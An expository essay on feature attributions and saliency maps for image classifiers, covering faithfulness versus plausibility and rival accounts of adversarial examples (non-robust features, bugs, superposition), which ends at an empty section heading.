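# Faithfulness and plausibility of feature attributions for brittle classifiers

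## What a feature attribution says, and the two standards it is held to

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The parts may be words in a film review or pixels in a photograph. For images, people usually draw the scores as a saliency map, a second picture in which brighter pixels have larger scores. Developers use attributions to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a program's recommendation. Both uses depend on the scores accurately reflecting how the classifier produced its output. That is hard to check when the classifier is brittle, meaning that it is accurate on ordinary inputs but wrong after changes too small for people to notice.

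In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) plotted a saliency map for the class "gazelle" on a photograph of a gazelle that an image network had labeled correctly. The map's bright points were scattered over the picture and only roughly matched the animal or anything else a person would pick out. Those pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the method of computing the map may be at fault. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they could not tell in advance which explanation was right, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treated the question as uncertain.

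### From class scores to a map

An image classifier takes an image $x$, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes a number $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. A final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Attribution methods often explain a class's score rather than its softmax probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) chose the score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* because a class's probability can rise merely when other classes' scores fall. If three classes score 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.67. If the second score falls to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.79, although its own score has not changed.

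The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

The motivation comes from linear models. If $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the size of each weight in $w_c$ shows how strongly the corresponding pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which can be computed in a single backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the gradient as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object.

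Even in the linear case, the gradient cannot show what mattered in a particular image, because it is $w_c$ for every image, as Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They started by imagining a mask that fades each pixel towards zero and asking how fast the score changes as the fading begins. The answer is the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, known as gradient times input. For a linear model, this is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. However, Smilkov and colleagues noted that if black has the value 0, this method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises it. Multiplying by the pixel values can also make a crisp edge in the photograph reappear in the map when the gradient contains no edge.

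Both methods fail where a score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as a black image, and collects the gradient along the straight line between the two:

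$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $F$ is the output under study, $\partial_i F$ is its derivative with respect to pixel $i$, and $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the one-variable example, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in $F$. In general, the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A pixel that equals its baseline value still always scores zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels again score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*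 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

SmoothGrad starts from a different worry, that the gradient may fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

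Smilkov and colleagues found little visible change beyond 50 samples and preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values.

Two other common families are Grad-CAM and masking methods. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each feature map in a network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the maps up. The result is a coarse heat map of the regions that raise the score. Masking methods, such as Fong and Vedaldi's, search for the smallest region whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply.

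Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) observe in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that, for a linear classifier, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and the integral in integrated gradients are essentially the same vector. They differ when the score is not linear in the input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that an attribution map means little unless the reader knows which baseline, path or kind of perturbation produced it.

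### Networks that tiny changes can fool

The same year that Simonyan and colleagues drew their gradient maps, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that image networks make mistakes of a peculiar kind. Starting from an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

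The altered images, which they named adversarial examples, looked the same as the originals. In one set of examples, a well-known network labelled every altered image "ostrich". The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly when random noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller.

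*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with simple arithmetic. Suppose a linear score has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and an attacker changes every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixel values even though no single value changes noticeably. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the score rises by about 10.5. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03.

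Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the attack direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. Networks can also be brittle without any training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This distance is essentially the smallest possible, and one step along the gradient finds the examples. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much and smooth activation functions,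 so it does not cover the standard ReLU.

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues matters for attributions because of what it computes. Where $J$ is the loss used in training and $y$ the true label, it sets

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, $\nabla_x J$ equals $\sum_k P_k \nabla_x S_k - \nabla_x S_y$, a weighted sum of the input gradients that saliency maps display. So the map meant to explain the answer "gazelle" also shows, roughly, how to change the image so that the classifier no longer gives that answer.

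Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change $\delta$ in an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is taken over the network's parameters $\theta$, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the training loop attacks each example with repeated gradient steps and then trains on the result. Their best networks kept an accuracy of 89 per cent on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

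Training on random noise protects a network much less than adversarial training does, though the literature often calls networks trained either way robust. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses the term for a network trained on images with Gaussian noise. When Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on digits, adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Two networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 per cent under attack.

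### Faithfulness and plausibility

Calling the gazelle map bad could mean that it misrepresents the network or that it makes no sense to the viewer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating these complaints. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

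Jacovi and Goldberg most firmly recommend keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people do their work is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had no role in any prediction.

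Human-drawn correct answers have the same problem. A common measure of plausibility for images counts how many of the highest-scoring pixels fall inside an outline of the object drawn by a person. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients marked pixels on the leaf beneath a cabbage butterfly. This measure treats those pixels as mistakes, even though the network may well have used the leaf as evidence.

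Selvaraju and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two standards, because a fully faithful explanation of a deep network would be the entire network, which nobody can read. One of their demonstrations shows how easily viewers can read too much into a convincing map. They altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99 per cent and "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still located them correctly, which Selvaraju and colleagues took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. The maps may be accurate about which regions raise the boxer score, but they don't explain why the network answered "airliner", and a viewer who saw only the "boxer" map could not tell that the network had misclassified the image.

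Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so someone will eventually find an input on which a given method fails, and collecting such counterexamples teaches little. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or in a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. By this standard, a method could work well on an adversarially trained network and poorly on a brittle one with the same architecture. Faithfulness also becomes harder to measure, because a single counterexample is not enough to reject a method.

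### When a test goes badly

An alternative to relying on people's impressions is to experiment on the network. In 2015, Samek and colleagues proposed randomising the pixels with the highest attribution scores and measuring how far the class score falls. Removal tests of this sort, which delete or restore pixels in order of their attribution scores, are now the usual way to measure faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the class score might fall either because the test destroyed what the network was using or because the network had not been trained on images with randomised patches. They reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished between a misbehaving model, a misbehaving attribution method and artefacts of the altered inputs.

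"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives up on such tests and chooses a method by its axioms instead. Axioms constrain the method, but they don't help with the gazelle example. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness for any network, including a brittle one, and the attributions in a map that looks like noise can still sum to exactly the right total.

Brittleness makes the three possible causes harder to tell apart because it affects all of them. A brittle network may rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see, so a strange map could be accurate. If the score changes steeply and irregularly around the image, the gradient can correctly describe infinitesimal changes and still be almost useless for predicting the effect of larger ones. Whether to blame the method or the network is then a matter of taste. The altered inputs are also suspect, because small alterations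 can drastically change a brittle network's output.

Suppose an experimenter takes the hundred brightest pixels in the gazelle map and paints them grey in the photograph, and the gazelle score drops sharply. Those pixels may have been the evidence the network used, or the drop may be a response to the grey specks themselves, which form a new pattern. Because the specks are placed exactly where the gradient shows the score to be most sensitive, they are more like an attack than randomly placed specks would be. If the score hardly moves instead, the map may be wrong, or the same evidence may have been available to the network elsewhere in the picture.

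Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem while building their masking method. They searched for the smallest deletion that would stop the network from recognising the object, but the optimisation found deletions that worked for the wrong reason. The mask for a cup consisted of fine swirls along the rim, and the mask for a pole consisted of sharp artefacts in the sky, with the pole untouched. Both masks lowered the scores as required, so in that sense they were true of the network. Fong and Vedaldi wanted to describe how the network behaves on natural images, so they forced the masks to be smooth, coarse and tolerant of small shifts. This makes the masks much easier to read, but it also rules out any mask made of scattered single pixels, and an accurate account of the gazelle might have looked like that.

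## Patterns that classifiers use and people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image networks use patterns too faint or too fine for people to notice, as the gazelle network may have done, and that many adversarial examples exist because of this. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor features people recognize, such as a tail or a pair of ears, over equally predictive patterns that people cannot see.

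### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks, and another might be a weighted sum of pixels with no everyday name. They consider two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

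$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to the image $x$, and the infimum gives the worst case over those changes. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class.

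The classifier in this framework outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features plus a bias $b$, $C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(b + \sum_f w_f f(x)\big)$. Ordinary training increases the correlation between this total and the label, whether the correlation comes from robust or non-robust features. Adversarial training penalizes reliance on features that the attacker can reverse.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

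To show that real photographs contain useful, non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues used a five-step procedure to build a training set that looks almost entirely mislabelled.

1. Train an ordinary network on the normal data. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image network.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$. In one version $t$ is random. In the other $t$ is fixed by $y$: it is always the next class in the list, so every bird gets the target "cat" and every deer the target "dog".
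3. Change the image slightly so that the network answers $t$, by solving $x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L_C(x', t)$, where $L_C$ is the network's loss.
4. Give the changed image the label $t$ and put it in a new training set.
5. Train a new network on this set in the ordinary way, and test it on untouched images with their correct labels.

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon$ was 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. People still see a bird in an image that is now labeled "cat". The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad animal classes.

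| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random $t$ | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed $t$ | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the attacks had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned quirks that predict nothing in unaltered photographs. It would then have done no better than guessing, which gives 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. So the changes must have contained patterns that correlate with the label "cat" in real photographs.

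The fixed version is the harder test, because the visible shapes in its training set perfectly predict the wrong labels. A network that learned those shapes would call every bird in the test set a cat. The new network gave this shifted answer on 16.2 per cent of the test images and the correct one on 43.7 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in steps 1 and 3. Such a network resists small changes, so the attack could add little to the images. The network trained on these images learned the shapes, giving the shifted answer 65.5 per cent of the time and the correct one 5.8 per cent.

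The random version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it slightly towards whichever label the image receives. A network could learn from that small shift, even though the feature is robust. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect by training a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 using only features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy after training on the random version, but only 6.81 per cent after training on the fixed version, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed version.

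Goh also found a loophole in the definitions (*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, 2019). He mixed a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing, and the mixture counted as useful and non-robust even though all its predictive power came from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but the fixed version of the experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on such a mixture would change only the fragile part, so the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on the test set.

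In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features instead of isolating them. For each training image $x$, they adjusted another, randomly chosen image until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to $x$, then gave the adjusted image the label of $x$. Ordinary training on this "robustified" set produced a network with 85.4 per cent accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 48.2 per cent under attacks of size 0.25, compared with 95.3 and 4.5 per cent for ordinary training on the original images. The same training procedure produced a much less brittle network on different images, so brittleness is partly a property of the data.

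### An exact map that looks like static

A small artificial problem shows how non-robust features can affect a feature attribution. It resembles a construction by Goh, who combined many weak, fragile features of truck and frog photographs into a single useful one and credited the idea to Tsipras and colleagues.

Suppose each picture has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and one visible cue $c$, such as the shape of an animal's ears. The cue equals $y$ in 95 per cent of pictures and $-y$ in the rest. Each picture also has 10,000 faint coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_{10{,}000}$, which could be the pixels of a 100 by 100 image. Given the label, these coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single faint coordinate matches the label with probability $\Phi(0.03)$, about 51.2 per cent, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative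 distribution function.

The average of all 10,000 is far more reliable, because averaging divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$:

$$\bar{x} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0.03\,y,\; 0.01^2\big), \qquad P(\mathrm{sign}(\bar{x}) = y) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.87\%$$

A classifier that answers with the sign of $\bar{x}$ therefore beats the visible cue easily. If an attacker shifts every faint coordinate by 0.06 against the label, which is small compared with their ordinary spread of 1, the mean of $\bar{x}$ moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$ and accuracy falls to 0.13 per cent. The attack changes the usefulness of the scaled average, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, from about 0.95 to about −0.95.

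This classifier is linear, so gradient times input is exact. The gradient is 1/10,000 at every pixel, and pixel $i$ receives $x_i / 10{,}000$, its true share of the score $S = \bar{x}$. In a typical picture with $y = +1$, about 5,120 pixels have positive scores and 4,880 have negative ones, in no visible arrangement. The label contributes 0.03 to each pixel's value and chance contributes about 1, so the map looks like static. The raw gradient is a uniform grey, which is no more helpful to a viewer. A map that highlighted the ears would look more sensible, but it would be false, because reversing the cue $c$ would never change the classifier's answer.

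The most accurate possible classifier for this problem uses both kinds of evidence, and its map is more treacherous. By Bayes' rule, its score is

$$S = 2.94\,c + 0.06 \sum_i x_i$$

where 2.94 is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$. It is right about 99.95 per cent of the time, and the same attack cuts that to about 0.6 per cent. Gradient times input gives the cue a score of 2.94 in either direction, while a faint coordinate typically gets about 0.06. On the map, the ears stand out brightly against a dim background of static, and a viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier recognises the animal by its ears. But the faint scores add up to about 18 on average, six times the cue's contribution. Every number on this map is correct, and the impression it leaves is wrong, because people notice the brightest point and do not sum ten thousand dim ones.

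### Whether an explanation can be both meaningful and faithful

Ilyas and colleagues drew a conclusion about explanations from their experiments. While models rely on non-robust features, they wrote, we cannot expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". Their reasoning can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary image classifiers rely on useful, non-robust features.
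2. People cannot make sense of those features.
3. A faithful explanation has to report the features on which the classifier relied.
4. So a faithful explanation of such a classifier contains parts that people cannot make sense of, and an explanation that people fully understand leaves out something the classifier used.

They inferred that explanation methods with built-in visual priors hide evidence the model uses, and that producing legible explanations requires changing how models are trained.

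The relabelled-data experiment supports the first premise by showing that the patterns can be learned and that ordinary training picks them up. It does not measure how much of an ordinary network's score on an ordinary photograph comes from them. An adversarial example alone does not establish that a classifier relies on them either. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that puts a large weight on something that predicts nothing in natural images. Suppose the artificial problem had one more coordinate, equal to 0 in every ordinary picture, and the classifier gave it a large weight. An attacker could exploit that coordinate, and the gradient would rank it first, but it would contribute nothing to any ordinary decision. How much faithfulness an explanation must lose to be legible therefore depends on the classifier and the image. If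 invisible patterns supply a tenth of a score, a legible account of the rest may be faithful enough for many purposes.

The second premise does not follow from the definitions, which depend on the attacker's options and not on human perception. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes count as small. In the 10,000-coordinate problem, an attacker who may move each coordinate by 0.06 can reverse the average. If the rule instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes to 1, the attacker can move every coordinate by only 0.01, and the classifier based on the average is still right 97.7 per cent of the time. The feature is non-robust under the first rule and robust under the second, though it is equally hard for people to see in both cases.

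People may also understand a feature that they cannot see. No one could read the static in the artificial example, but "the classifier outputs $+1$ when the average of the faint coordinates is above zero" is a complete, faithful and meaningful description. This is possible because the pattern is simple when described in terms of the whole picture instead of single pixels. If the classifier had weighted the pixels by 10,000 unrelated plus and minus signs, no such description would exist.

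Patterns in real images might be described similarly, for example by spatial frequency, which separates gradual changes of brightness across a picture from fine detail. When Goh broke truck and frog photographs into component patterns, the high-frequency ones were both less useful and less robust, which made them candidates for the pooling described earlier. Engstrom and colleagues also discuss networks that learn to classify photographs from the high-frequency part alone. "The network relies on fine detail around the animal's outline" would be a meaningful explanation, even if nobody could pick out the detail by eye. It would still be partial, because it identifies the kind of pattern but not the specific pattern that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

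The third premise is too strong for saliency maps, because a map shows only where the evidence is. A network might recognise dogs by a texture in their fur that people cannot see. A faithful map would then cover the dog, and viewers would find it plausible. Faithfulness and plausibility therefore do not conflict when an explanation gives only the location of the evidence. Viewers would be wrong only if they assumed that the network relied on features they can see, such as the muzzle or ears.

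*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features typically respond to small patterns that mean nothing to people but are entangled with larger patterns people can interpret. If that is right, faithful maps will often highlight sensible parts of the picture for reasons that have little to do with why those parts look sensible. Counting the bright pixels inside the outline of a dog in the picture would give such a map a high score, but could not detect that a viewer had misunderstood which patterns the classifier used.

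The argument therefore holds best for explanations that try to show, pixel by pixel, which pattern the classifier used. These explanations face a conflict between faithfulness and plausibility to the extent that the classifier depends on patterns people cannot recognize by looking.

### Rival accounts of adversarial examples

Several researchers dispute the first premise, or at least the account of adversarial examples behind it. The dispute matters for explanations because it concerns whether the strange pixels in an attribution map are evidence about the world, defects of one network, or by-products of how networks store information.

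Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry no useful features and reported them in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a comment in the online journal *Distill* on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. His attack pushed an image towards the target class for one network while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same task, on the correct answer. Any pattern that belonged to the target class would have moved the other ten as well, so the attack had to avoid such patterns. It still fooled the original network 99.3 per cent of the time, but a newly trained network only 1.7 per cent of the time. A standard attack of the same size fooled a newly trained network 82.5 per cent of the time.

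Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images. The new network gave the correct answer on 2.8 per cent of the test images and the shifted answer on 70.8 per cent, so it had learned the visible shapes and nothing useful from the attack. With standard attacks of the same size, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 per cent. His attacks were five times larger than those of Ilyas and colleagues, so his figures are better compared with each other than with theirs.

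Nakkiran also showed that a network can become brittle on data that, he claimed, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust.

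Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. Others come from defects in the network. An explanation is correct to show scattered pixels that reflect useful features, because those pixels are evidence. Pixels that reflect a defect may have played no part in classifying the photograph, even though they accurately indicate how the network would respond to an unusual change. A gradient map mixes the two because it records both kinds of sensitivity. Nakkiran's method suggests separating them by testing whether a pattern influences many independently trained networks, since one that does is more likely to be a feature of the data. Engstrom and colleagues drew the same connection, noting that a new network learns nothing from attacks that fail to transfer between networks.

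Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, offered a different interpretation of the main experiment. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the mistakes carry information about the first network, and that the relabelled-data experiment is a special case of the same process, known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the first network passes on features that work on real images, as they had originally hypothesised.

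Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not prove that the data contain patterns people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that his first network might have called a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, which anyone can see. Unlike Wallace's result, the relabelled-data experiment bears on what people cannot see. Its labels were assigned at random or by a fixed rule, so only the tiny changes to the pixels could carry what the first network had learned.

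### Shortcuts, interference and unconstrained directions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features help a classifier trained on labels, but deny that this makes them truly useful. They built CIFAR-10 training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features, using the image-matching method behind the robustified set. They then trained networks on these sets without labels in three ways: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. To measure how much each network had learned, they put a simple classifier on top of it. Networks trained on robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the accuracy reached with natural images under every method, while those trained on non-robust features kept 31 per cent under the worst. Li and colleagues call non-robust features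 shortcuts that suit one way of training.

They also found that networks trained on the robustified images are much less robust under stronger attacks than the original results suggested. This weakens the case for blaming the data alone. It does little to make faithful explanations easier for people to understand, because an explanation of a classifier that takes a shortcut has to show the shortcut, whether or not the same pattern would help a network trained in another way. But someone studying the subject of the photographs, such as a doctor hoping to learn a new sign of disease, would have less reason to expect to find one in a network's strange pixels.

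Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions in which to store them, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ in a layer's activations, and because the directions cannot all be at right angles, they overlap. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_j^\top v_i)$$

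where $h$ is the layer's activation vector and $a_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. The sum is interference. On ordinary images few features are active, so it stays small. An attacker can make it large by nudging many features at once. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the "cat" reading, as much as a feature that is fully present.

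Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Greater superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, a ResNet18, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network, a sparse autoencoder, could rebuild the activations from a small number of features. The autoencoder did better on the adversarially trained versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last layer they studied, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean ones. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in the ResNet18, so they could not show that it causes brittleness there.

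Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between class directions to predict adversarial attacks. In small linear networks, they calculated the most damaging input change, and attacks found by gradient steps matched it closely (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In image classifiers, the overlaps also predicted the side effects of attacks. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the researchers compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary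 for adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's robustness depends on how the network stores it. The same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle in one where it interferes with them. Gorton and Lewis similarly reinterpret the relabelled-data result, arguing that the attacks contain jumbled combinations of useful parts. If so, pixel maps may look noisy because each pixel reflects small effects on many features, even though the features might be meaningful one at a time. An explanation that lists the active features inside the network could then be faithful and legible even for a brittle classifier, which Ilyas and colleagues thought we could not expect. Producing such a list requires identifying the features correctly, which is still a research problem for the inner layers of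 real networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, turn from individual features to the whole set of images that a network accepts as a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network gave the class a probability above 90 per cent. To estimate the set's dimension, they used the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

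$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This number is 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. Because volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently classifies vastly more images as "cat" than people would, and almost all of them look like noise. These images occupy nearly every dimension of the space, so some lie close to any given image, and a small change to a photo of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as "cat".

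Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have lower measured dimension, although the most robust still measured about 250. The measurement method probably contributes to this correlation. The samples begin as random noise, which varies equally in all directions, so if a tiny adjustment is enough to move them into the class, they remain almost as varied as they began. A short distance to the class therefore tends to produce a high measured dimension, whichever of the two causes the other.

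If Salvatore and colleagues are right, there may be no hidden pattern for an explanation to reveal. Ilyas and colleagues describe a network that uses positive evidence for "cat" that people cannot see. In the account based on dimension, the network has failed to rule out most of what is not a cat, so it can accept an image because nothing in it counts against "cat". A map of the pixels that support "cat" cannot show that failure, however accurate its scores are. Salvatore and colleagues also found differences between classes of a single network. In one of the most robust networks, samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. Samples for its higher-dimensional classes still looked like noise. A map for "deer" might therefore deserve a more literal reading than a map for a higher-dimensional class from the same network.

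## Why input gradients look like noise in brittle networks and clearer in robust ones

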